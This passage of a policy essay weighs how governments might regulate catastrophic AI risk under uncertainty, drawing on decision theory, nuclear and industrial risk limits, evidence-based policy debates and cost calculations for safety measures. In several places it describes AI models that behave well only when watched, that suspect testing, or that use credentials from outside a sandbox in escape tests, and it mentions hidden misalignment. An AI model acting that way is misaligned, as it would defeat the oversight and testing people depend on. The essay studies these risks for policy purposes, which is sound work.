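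Precaution can also use up money needed for other problems. Sunstein imagines a society that faces many potential catastrophes of unknown probability, along with other extremely bad hazards, some of which are 90% likely. If it follows maximin, it may spend so much on a single potential catastrophe that it can do nothing about the near-certain harms.

Gardiner responds to the problem of invented worst cases by counting only credible threats. Manski similarly wants the list of possible worlds to come from plausible theory combined with the available data. This excludes fantasies, but as Sunstein points out, anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has already made a judgement about its probability. The size of the estimate therefore matters even under maximin, because it affects which columns are included in the table. An adviser who puts the risk at 1 in 1,000,000 can argue for leaving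 out the catastrophe column, while one who puts it at 1 in 100 cannot. Such a threshold has the same weaknesses as the probability cut-offs discussed earlier, including sudden policy changes when an estimate crosses it.

The worst cases of a halt have to pass the same test. A pandemic that humanity could survive only with advanced AI may be credible, and so may a halt that drives development into secret military laboratories. Advocates of a halt can reasonably reply that these disasters are less final than extinction, but they still need to include them in the comparison. A fair comparison would give the halt a different score in each scenario.

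Some economists reject the idea of deciding without probabilities because they think everyone already uses them. Milton Friedman argued that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, since their choices reveal one. In the payoff table, a minister who chooses a halt over testing acts as if p were above 57%. Sunstein replies that we could also infer probabilities from how his two Labradors react to cars and strangers, but this doesn't mean the dogs know the odds. He is right, and a probability inferred from a minister's choice isn't evidence about AI. It is still a useful check on the decision, because a minister who halts AI should be able to explain why it makes sense to act as if catastrophe were more likely than not.

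Complete ignorance is probably rare. Sunstein thinks regulators can usually put some bounds on the size of a risk, and that these are sometimes enough to make a decision. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, the government should adopt it without knowing where in that range the benefits fall. When regulators can't set even rough bounds, and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, Sunstein considers strong protective measures against AI reasonable, even if they turn out to be more than was needed.

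### Testing policies against many futures

Robust decision-making starts from a policy instead of a forecast. Analysts test the policy against very many plausible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and revise it to handle them. RAND's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* describes the aim as better decisions, not better predictions. The resulting policy may not be the best in any single future, but it should be acceptable in nearly all of them.

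Climate researchers have gone furthest with this approach. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) combines parts of published models into 100 different models of the climate and the economy. Each model produces a candidate policy. The researchers test these policies across a range of possible futures and rank the policies by their largest regret. They average over uncertain numbers within each model but don't assign probabilities to the models, because experts have no strong consensus on which is right. They conclude that a policy robust to this disagreement cuts emissions faster.

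The same method can improve on the payoff table, which has only three columns and fixed scores. Suppose a policy is acceptable if it is never more than 100 points worse than the best alternative. Light rules fail when AI is catastrophic by default, and a halt fails when AI is safe. Testing passes in all three worlds, and would fail in the last only if its score dropped below −110. An analyst would next ask what could make tests that ineffective. For example, dangerous models might behave well only during tests, or thieves might steal a model before the tests begin. The government could then add security rules, or decide in advance which test results would trigger a pause.

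*Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a proposal for using these methods in AI governance, compares ordinary scenario planning to preparing for a board game by memorising the opponent's most likely moves. It suggests that analysts generate tens of thousands of scenarios, covering events such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, which makes many of the most advanced chips. Software would pick out the groups of scenarios in which a policy does badly. Policymakers would then agree on signposts, observable events that would prompt them to switch to a plan they had already prepared. The proposal's author knew of nobody doing this for AI governance.

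*AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK Government Office for Science, takes a simpler approach by giving officials a small set of possible futures for testing policies. It stresses that these are not predictions. A small set is easier for ministers to discuss, but it may leave out the combination of events that would make a policy fail.

However many scenarios a model runs, somebody still has to decide what it contains and what counts as acceptable. Climate modellers can build on well-understood physics, but a model of AI catastrophe has to rely on guesses about technology and politics. The proposal for AI also warns that think tanks sharing one model might all make the same mistake, and that secrecy could hide a signpost until it is too late to prepare. Manski adds that decision theory covers only the possibilities that people have thought to list.

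## What level of risk do regulators tolerate?

Regulators of nuclear plants, aircraft and chemical works also have to make rules about disasters that have rarely or never happened. Many publish a tolerable-risk threshold, usually a yearly probability, and do not allow activities whose risk exceeds it. Operators estimate their own risk and compare it with the threshold.

### Limits for reactors, aircraft and chemical works

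Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sorts risks into three regions: unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. According to ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), a tolerable risk is one that people will live with for the sake of some benefit, as long as somebody controls it and keeps trying to reduce it. When a risk is broadly acceptable, inspectors normally stop pressing for improvements. These are the boundaries for accidents at a nuclear site:

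| Harm | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a given person outside the site | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1,000,000 a year |
| 100 or more deaths | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |

These figures guide inspectors but do not bind operators by law. ONR may let a plant run above the upper limit if the operator has no reasonable way to lower the risk quickly, as when the plant stores radioactive material that would stay dangerous after a shutdown.

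Under American nuclear goals, the risk of death from reactor accidents should be no more than 0.1% of the risk that Americans face from certain other sources, and designers must show that they expect damage to a reactor's core less than once in 10,000 years (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, *Affirmative safety*, 2024).

The FAA's limit of about one in a billion applies to each hour of flight and each kind of catastrophic failure. A fleet of 10,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year could have an average of one failure of each kind every 33 years and stay within the limit. Doubling the fleet would double the expected number of failures. A limit on each AI model would have the same weakness, because the total risk would grow with the number of models.

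In 2001, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) extended the nuclear approach to industrial sites. Under its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. About 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded that level when HSE later estimated their risks. Yet in its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, HSE told inspectors not to enforce improvements on those grounds alone, so even a regulator's numerical threshold may not act as a hard limit.

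### As low as reasonably practicable

British law requires operators to reduce every risk as low as is reasonably practicable (ALARP), even when the risk is already below a limit. They may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove, a test that comes from a 1949 case against the National Coal Board. In HSE's summary of the duty, operators must say what more they could do and why they haven't done it.

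Suppose a better valve would prevent an average of 0.01 deaths a year for 20 years, or 0.2 deaths in all. HSE valued preventing a death at about £1.65 million in 2008, so the valve is worth about £330,000. In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the operator should pay up to that much. Under ALARP, the operator must pay up to a multiple of that amount, and the multiple rises as the risk approaches the intolerable level. The guidance mentions a maximum of 10, at which the operator would have to pay up to £3.3 million.

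The same tilt towards safety would make little difference to someone who thinks the risk from AI is tiny. Even a multiple of 10 would not justify Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion for AI safety if the risk were 1 in 1,000,000.

ALARP is more helpful when nobody trusts the estimate. HSE expects every site to follow established good practice "irrespective of situation based risk estimates", and only then asks whether the operator should go further. An AI regulator could likewise expect developers to follow good practice in security or testing before release, though good practice in AI is only a few years old and nobody knows how much risk it removes.

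### From a hundred deaths to a billion

Regulators usually demand lower probabilities for accidents that kill more people. They plot this as an F-N curve, which shows the highest tolerable frequency (F) of accidents that kill at least N people. HSE's guidance assumes a slope of −1 on logarithmic scales, so an accident with ten times as many deaths has to be ten times less likely. If we extend ONR's upper limit in this way, the calculation is

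limit for N deaths = limit for 100 deaths × 100/N

1. The limit for 100 deaths is 1 in 100,000 a year.
2. A billion deaths is 10 million times as many.
3. The limit for a billion deaths is therefore 1 in 100,000 divided by 10 million, or one in a trillion a year.

Starting from the industrial figure of 50 deaths once in 5,000 years gives 1 in 100 billion. The table compares the three levels of AI risk with the nuclear limit, both scaled and unscaled.

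| Chance of catastrophe over ten years | Chance per year | Multiple of the limit for 100 or more deaths | Multiple of the scaled limit for a billion deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 1 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 100 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.01 | 100,000 |

The lowest estimate of AI catastrophic risk is right at the edge of what the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) considers broadly acceptable before scaling. With scaling, it is 100,000 times too high, so even someone who thinks the danger from AI is close to fanciful would have to call it intolerable.

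One in a trillion a year is hard to take literally, though. It is much lower than the yearly chance that an asteroid at least 10 kilometres wide will hit the Earth, which is about 1 in 15 billion. It also applies to one plant, while the AI estimates cover a whole industry. A thousand plants at the limit would have a combined risk of one in a billion a year, and the lowest AI estimate is only a hundred times higher. Nobody could ever show that a system met the limit either, because, as with the particle accelerators, an argument for such a tiny number is far more likely to contain a mistake than the disaster is to happen.

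Regulators disagree about how much risk to tolerate even for accidents much smaller than an AI catastrophe. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million in Britain, for transporting dangerous substances, to 1 in 100 billion in Switzerland, for fixed installations and tunnels. Most regulators appear to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and few seem to have derived them from a systematic comparison of costs and benefits. The limits are therefore decent evidence of what regulators will tolerate, but weak evidence of how much risk society should accept from something new.

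### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues compare two kinds of limit for AI. A risk threshold is the highest acceptable probability of a given harm. A capability threshold is an ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, that triggers extra safeguards once a model has it. Capabilities are easier to measure than risk, but they are only a rough guide to it, because risk also depends on how many people would misuse the model and how well society could defend itself.

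Koessler and colleagues advise choosing a tolerable risk first, using it to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous, and then relying mainly on tests of those capabilities. Suppose a regulator lets a new model add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills thousands. If ten groups a year would attempt one with the model's help, the model may raise each group's chance of success by at most 1 in 100,000. Analysts then have to judge how much biological skill a model would need to exceed that limit. All of these numbers are uncertain, so Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions for now, but not determine them.

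A threshold chosen in advance stops a company from measuring the risk and then deciding that the result is acceptable. But it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate different steps, so that one estimates how much a model helps someone obtain a pathogen and another how much the model helps them release it. Total risk can also keep rising while every company stays within its limit, if each counts only the risk it adds to that from its competitors' models.

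At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) advise companies and governments on setting these thresholds in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. They recommend wide safety margins, "good, not perfect" thresholds, and erring on the side of safety when data are scarce. They do not offer definitive likelihoods. Their definition of intolerable risk also includes inequality and unwelcome changes to social norms, which are much harder than deaths to turn into a yearly limit.

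### Asking developers for proof

Wasil and colleagues propose an approach called affirmative safety, in which a regulator sets a maximum for each kind of risk and a company may develop or release an advanced model only after showing that it stays below each maximum. As an illustration, they suggest a maximum of 1 in 100,000 for the risk of a loss of control that could lead to extinction.

The limit of 1 in 100,000 has no stated time period. If it is yearly, it equals the British limit for a nuclear accident that kills 100 people, so it makes no allowance for the far larger number of lives at stake with AI. AI would exceed the limit tenfold if the risk is 1 in 1,000 per decade, and fall well below it if the risk is 1 in 1,000,000 per decade. The limit also applies to each developer separately, so ten companies that only just met it would together pose a risk of about 1 in 10,000 a year.

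Developers could offer evidence from a model's behaviour, internal workings and training, and from their own security and emergency plans. In one test that Wasil and colleagues describe, a developer receives 100 models that give identical answers. An unknown number follow instructions only when they believe someone is watching. The developer has to identify these by examining the models' internals. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues knew of no findings from research on models' internals that could meaningfully strengthen a safety case.

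Ordinary testing can't establish that a model's failure rate is very low. If a model passes n independent tests without failing, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 with that confidence would take about 300,000 tests without a failure, and even those would prove little about a model that behaves better when it detects signs of a test.

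Engineers get around this problem with probabilistic risk assessment, which became prominent during the Apollo space programme. They trace each sequence of failures that could cause a disaster and combine the probabilities. If a pump and its backup each fail to start 1 time in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both fail 1 time in 1,000,000.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to use the method without such failure rates. Assessors examine a model's abilities, knowledge and available tools, and trace how each might lead to harm in the wider world. They record their evidence and assumptions and place each risk in a broad band of likelihood and severity, such as a factor of ten. A workbook then combines the results into a report card. Bands this wide could usefully separate a 1 in 100 risk from a 1 in 1,000,000 risk,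 but they can't make the underlying judgements more reliable.

### What the EU's code requires

The European Union lets AI companies decide how much risk is tolerable. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign the code must estimate the probability and severity of each serious risk, but they can use words such as "moderate" or "unlikely" instead of numbers.

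They also have to define measurable tiers of risk, based mainly on capabilities, and explain how these keep the risk acceptable. They add a safety margin in case their tests miss something or users get around the safeguards. If they judge the risks unacceptable, they cannot go ahead until they have added protections and reassessed the model.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies must set their criteria in advance, so they can't loosen them just before a launch. But the code sets no maximum probability, so two companies could choose limits that differ by a factor of a thousand if each could justify its choice. Britain's nuclear regulator, by contrast, sets the targets itself, though operators can argue about how to reduce a risk.

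### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed risk assessments, but summarizes them in words rather than numbers. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that Anthropic's models would act against their developers' intentions and substantially contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible" in February 2026, and the risk from Mythos Preview very low "but higher than for previous models" in April.

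The rating rose to "low" in August after incidents during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It was still "low" for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

A change from "very low" to "low" might mean that the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold. Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty, which is a sensible reason to raise an estimate but doesn't show how much the estimate rose. The words are also easy to confuse. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its report on Mythos 5 because the summary described the risk as "low" while the main text described it as "very low".

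The test results don't explain the ratings either. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed test environment), and most could be solved only by escaping it. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in only 3.1%, yet Mythos 5 had the lower risk rating. The two ratings may be consistent, because Mythos 5.2 is more capable and more often suspects that it is being tested, which makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to Help Net Security. Without probabilities, outsiders can't tell how much weight Anthropic gave each factor.

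The steps of the argument have the same problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) says that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment, meaning that a model secretly has goals its developers don't want, is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from pervasive hidden misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Suppose "somewhat likely" means 60%. If "very unlikely" means 1 in 100, the chance that the misalignment exists and the safeguards fail is 0.4%, which is above 1 in 1,000. If it means 1 in 10,000, the chance is 0.004%, which is below 1 in 1,000.

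In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the close decisions in these assessments "a function of vibes" and asks how high a score would have triggered the next biology threshold. Mowshowitz still thinks most of the decisions are good and tentatively agrees with the "low" rating, but does not agree with Anthropic's decision about AI-accelerated research.

Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a precise probability can make a guess look like a measurement, and describing risk in words avoids this. A range such as 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 a year would also avoid most of that false precision, and a regulator could compare it with a limit. A "low" rating for today's models doesn't imply a low risk over the next decade. Hubinger, who helped review the pilot report, puts the ten-year risk above 10%.

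### How far does the engineering comparison go?

Engineering limits are useful because engineers can often estimate whether a plant meets them, since they know how often generators, transformers and circuit breakers fail. A modern AI model has no parts with known failure rates, and Wisakanto and colleagues add that it may find ways to fail that its designers never considered. Backup systems are also harder to rely on, because two AI monitors may miss the same problem.

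The nuclear regulator ONR does not use its numerical framework for sabotage or theft, because an "intelligent adversary" plans around the defences. Instead, it judges the threat, the attractiveness of the target and the possible consequences. Terrorists who misuse AI can also plan around defences, as can an AI that tries to escape human control. Nuclear security is therefore probably a better model for these dangers than reactor safety, but it does not set a yearly probability that AI regulators could copy.

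The benefits also differ, because a nuclear plant supplies electricity that another power station could provide, while AI might speed up growth and medical research across the whole economy. American regulators compared nuclear power's risks with those of coal. Koessler and colleagues accept that larger benefits can justify looser limits. In Jones's model, with γ at 2, a one-time extinction risk of up to 4.9% is worth taking for faster growth alone. Even spread over ten years, that risk is billions of times the scaled nuclear limit. A sceptic can fairly object that a limit designed for power stations ignores most of what society would give up by delaying AI. The reply is that a delay postpones most of these benefits, while extinction ends them, so they do not by themselves justify accepting a risk that developers could remove by waiting.

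AI companies often argue that if they stopped, a less careful rival would take their place. When Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) judges whether an operator has done enough, it considers only what the operator controls. If closing one site would increase the danger at another, ONR considers this separately, when it decides what action to take. If AI were regulated this way, a company could not use its rivals' recklessness to excuse its own missing safeguards, but a government could still consider those rivals before ordering the company to stop.

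## Should governments wait for better evidence?

A limit on risk is useful only if someone can tell whether a system exceeds it, and the evidence about AI is still poor. That evidence should improve, so a government that distrusts today's estimates might prefer to wait. Waiting avoids imposing rules that turn out to be unnecessary, but the harm may become irreversible before better evidence is available.

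### A regulator with two chances to act

Suppose a rule would cost the economy $10 billion a year and completely prevent an AI disaster while it is in force. The disaster would cost $20 trillion, somewhat more than Covid-19 cost the United States. For the first T years nobody knows whether AI is dangerous, and after that everybody does. If a regulator acts at once and then learns that AI is safe, it can repeal the rule, but companies will spend $20 billion undoing what they built to comply. If it waits and then learns that AI is dangerous, it can adopt the rule then, unless the disaster has already happened.

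Let p be the chance of the disaster over ten years without the rule, and suppose it is equally likely to strike in any of those years. Leaving out some small terms, acting now is better if

10T + 20 < T × p/10 × 20,000

with all amounts in billions of dollars. The left side is what the early rule costs if AI turns out to be safe, and the right side is the expected loss from waiting.

If p is 1 in 100, each year of waiting costs $20 billion on average, twice the yearly cost of the rule, so a regulator that expects to learn nothing should act. But if the evidence will arrive in a year, waiting is better, because it costs $20 billion and acting costs $30 billion. The two options cost the same if the evidence takes two years to arrive.

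| Chance of disaster over ten years | Evidence in 1 year | Evidence in 5 years | Evidence in 5 years, repeal costs $100 billion | Rule costs $1 billion a year, free to repeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Wait | Act | Wait | Act |
| 1 in 1,000 | Wait | Wait | Wait | Act |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Wait | Wait | Wait | Wait |

If better evidence will come slowly, the case for acting now is stronger, because companies pay for repeal only once while the danger recurs every year. But if the risk is 1 in 1,000, a year's wait costs only $2 billion on average, so the $10 billion rule isn't worthwhile however long the evidence takes. This would change if the disaster were worse. By Shulman and Thornley's method, avoiding a global catastrophe is worth about $650 trillion for Americans alone. With that much at stake, the regulator should adopt even the $10 billion rule if the risk is 1 in 1,000, but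 should still wait if it is 1 in 1,000,000.

The example assumes that evidence arrives at the same speed whatever the regulator does. But a halt might delay evidence, because nobody would build the systems that could provide it, and a rule requiring testing might produce evidence sooner.

### Acemoglu and Lensman's case for slow adoption

Some harms become irreversible because people depend on a technology before they discover what is wrong with it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one, such as generative AI, that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster that damages every sector using it, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. For example, schools might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after finding that the chatbots harm learning.

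In this model, people learn by waiting. If μ is the chance that a disaster will ever come, and λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, then as long as nothing happens

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

In the paper's main example, μ, the chance that there will ever be a disaster, starts at 20%. If there is going to be one, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Twenty years without a disaster lower the chance to about 8%, and 40 lower it to about 3%. The damage is one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the technology can't switch back. The best policy is to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and add the others gradually. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8.

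Acemoglu and Lensman explain why a better technology can call for slower adoption. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a few years' delay matters less by comparison. When the possible damage is small, faster growth favours faster adoption.

The result depends heavily on the initial 20% chance of disaster, which Acemoglu and Lensman chose by doubling a survey's 10% median for existential risk, to allow for lesser harms. With their other inputs unchanged, a 1% chance shortens the time to full adoption to about 9 years in the slower-growth case and 15 in the faster one. At 0.1%, the times are about 16 months and two and a half years, respectively, and at 1 in 1,000,000 they are a day or less. Someone who thinks a disaster is very unlikely can therefore accept the model and still see almost no reason to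 wait.

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn just as much about the danger when no sector uses the technology as when every sector does. They argue that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but concede that early use might teach more, which would favour experiments in a few sectors. In their model, the technology also keeps improving while nobody uses it, so a delay does little harm. Real AI companies need customers to pay for much of their research, so a delay could slow their progress.

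In the model, each year without a disaster lowers the estimated risk. That would be a mistake if the danger depends on how capable AI is, because years without a disaster from weak systems provide little evidence about stronger ones.

Private companies bear only part of the damage from a disaster, so they adopt new technology too early. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can improve the outcome by temporarily keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors and letting companies in other sectors choose freely whether to adopt it.

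### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI, and called for an approach based on empirical evidence. Members of Congress had opposed the bill, writing that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models. That same year, seventeen researchers argued that policies that commit a government heavily should have to meet a high standard of evidence.

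*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that a high standard of evidence can stop governments from getting the evidence they are waiting for. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023. Some harms are hard to measure, and an unprecedented disaster leaves no evidence in advance. For example, the space shuttle *Challenger* had flown successfully nine times before it exploded.

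Casper and colleagues also compare today's calls for more evidence with those that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used to delay regulation. They report that five of the seventeen researchers had industry ties that the researchers' article didn't disclose, though a note added later said that several had unlisted affiliations. This is a reason to check the researchers' claims carefully, but it doesn't show that the claims are wrong. The tobacco comparison is imperfect, because by 1965 there was strong evidence that smoking killed people, and there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes.

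Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is to separate substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning a use, while process rules regulate how they work, for example by making them register large models. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list 15 measures, including outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025, they found that Britain and the United States each had only one fully in place, a government AI institute.

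In the two-period example, a process rule that brought the evidence forward by a year would save a waiting government $20 billion on average if the risk is 1 in 100, $2 billion if it is 1 in 1,000, and $2 million if it is 1 in 1,000,000. Reporting rules are therefore easy to justify at the two higher risk levels. They also counteract the advice lawyers often give companies not to put dangers in writing. But they mostly reveal what developers already know, and they won't help if the first clear evidence is the catastrophe itself.

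The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The seventeen researchers also wanted a registry, testing and incident reporting, though Casper and colleagues complain that the seventeen didn't say what regulators should do about any of these.

### When early rules harden

The best argument for waiting is that a government may base a rule on a forecast that turns out to be wrong, and then find the rule hard to change. Many AI proposals apply only to models whose training used more than a set amount of computing power. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) describes how developers then found that models gained new abilities when they could use more computing power to answer each question. A rule based only on training compute could miss some of the most capable systems and still burden harmless ones.

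Once companies have paid to comply with a rule, some will also defend it because it keeps out smaller rivals. Kolt and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act will be difficult to amend, although officials can update certain provisions without reopening the whole law. An American executive order on AI from October 2023 was much easier to undo, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. But if a rule is easy to repeal, a new government can drop it for reasons unrelated to evidence.

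Casper and colleagues agree that computing power is a poor guide to danger, but think it may be the only workable one until governments can evaluate models well. A badly chosen threshold would create some unnecessary paperwork if the rule only requires registration, but could cost billions if the rule bans models above the threshold. The objection that early rules become hard to change is therefore strong against bans but weak against registration, especially if the law expires unless legislators renew it.

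### Harms that multiply

Kolt and colleagues offer a different reason to act on incomplete information. They draw on complexity theory, which studies systems with many interacting parts, such as financial markets and power grids. A small failure in one part can spread to others, so the harm from delay may multiply rather than just add up, as the burdens of precaution do.

Suppose the number of computer systems affected by a fault in a widely used AI agent doubles every week. After ten weeks, the number is about 1,000 times as large, while ten weeks of precautions cost only ten times as much as one. Kolt and colleagues compare this to closing borders in a pandemic, which works best early, when officials know least. Once the disease is everywhere, a government may have excellent evidence but no effective way to act on it. They suggest, for example, that regulators might tighten safety standards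 when interim tests find a dangerous ability, without waiting for final results.

This argument works well for cyberattacks and failures that spread between connected systems. It is less convincing for a catastrophe that happens all at once, because there are no early cases to count and no spread to interrupt. The costs of precaution can also compound, since restrictions that slow economic growth can become more expensive the longer they last. Kolt and colleagues limit their claim to some cases, and say the main question is how closely an AI system is connected to others.

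### Acting when a warning sign appears

Governments can try to avoid choosing between acting now and waiting by making a conditional commitment. This is a promise to take particular steps if a specified warning sign, like the signposts in robust decision-making, appears. The commitment requires little until then, and people who disagree about the risk can all accept it, because those who think the risk is small expect never to have to take the steps.

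A promise to add safeguards once a warning sign appears fails if the sign comes too late. Suppose the sign appears 12 months before a dangerous capability, tests take three months to detect the sign, and developers then need six months to put safeguards in place. The safeguards are ready three months early. If AI progress doubles in speed, the capability arrives six months after the sign, but testing and safeguards still take nine months, so the safeguards come three months too late.

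Anthropic's safety policy contains a commitment of this kind. It applies if the pace at which the company's models improve doubles, AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the change, and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the policy covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met this threshold. It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and on "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. A document published a day earlier had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet the threshold. The statements are compatible because the earlier one was about a single model, while the filing was about the expected progress of the company's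 research.

Outside estimates were already close to the threshold of 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated from benchmark scores that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's overall judgement that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, probably mostly because of AI, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) Both ranges extend well above and below 2, so it is unclear from the data whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

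The warning also took a long time to become clear. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. In August, Anthropic reported that the acceleration was below a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR put the acceleration at 1.97 using figures in the private version, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold. If METR's estimate is right, by November Anthropic had made about two years' worth of progress in one. Anthropic told investors that it had previously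 failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.

Warnings based on expected effects come earlier but are harder to check. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Zinner adds that the redactions covered forecasts for future models, and that the filing doesn't include how much acceleration Anthropic expects, or when. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing the details could give competitors a roadmap for going faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on a forecast it can't examine.

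The threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Zinner describes plans to record critical development work, look for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems, and assess more thoroughly whether models have goals their developers don't want. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone. Because the consequences are fairly mild, it makes sense to act on a forecast. If the threshold triggered an expensive pause, Anthropic would have a strong reason to decide that an uncertain figure near 2 was 1.9.

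A government could deal with this by adopting light policies, such as closer monitoring, when it expects acceleration, and more burdensome ones once an outside evaluator has measured it. The evaluator would need access to the company's confidential data, and officials would have to prepare the more burdensome policies before they had the evaluator's results.

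## Which safety measures make sense if the risk is low?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". A reader commented on the essay that the policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. A policy that meets both conditions is a robust measure, meaning it does acceptably well across all credible estimates.

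Some policies make sense only if the risk is low. For example, a government could pay companies to let anyone download their most powerful models. This would benefit many businesses if the models were harmless, but it might also benefit terrorists if the models were dangerous.

Taken literally, Narayanan and Kapoor's condition is too strict. People are right to buy fire insurance even if their houses never burn down, because they can't know that in advance. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion, removes 1% of a 1 in 1,000 risk of global catastrophe, and has no other use. By Shulman and Thornley's method, it is worth about $6.5 billion, yet it fails the condition because it would be useless if the risk were negligible. The condition is useful for finding measures that nearly everyone can support, but failing it is not a good enough reason to reject a measure.

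### How much risk does each measure need?

Shulman and Thornley's figures imply that preventing a certain global catastrophe, one that kills at least 5 billion people, would be worth about $646 trillion to Americans. The lowest risk at which a measure is worthwhile is therefore

break-even risk = (cost − other benefits) ÷ (share of the risk removed × $646 trillion)

The table applies this to six measures, leaving out their other benefits. The costs and the share of risk each measure removes are illustrative guesses for the United States over ten years.

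| Measure | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Break-even risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | $200 million | 0.1% | about 1 in 3,200 |
| Whistleblower protection | $100 million | 0.1% | about 1 in 6,500 |
| Outside testing | $3 billion | 1% | about 1 in 2,200 |
| Safety research | $10 billion | 1% | about 1 in 650 |
| Licensing before release | $125 billion | 10% | about 1 in 500 |
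| Enforced pacing | $750 billion | 20% | about 1 in 170 |

At a risk of 1 in 1,000,000, none of the six measures comes close to being worthwhile if its only benefit is preventing a global catastrophe. Even whistleblower protection would be worthwhile only if the risk were about 150 times higher. When the risk is 1 in 1,000,000, the case for any of the measures depends on its other benefits, including preventing smaller disasters.

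### Reporting and whistleblowing

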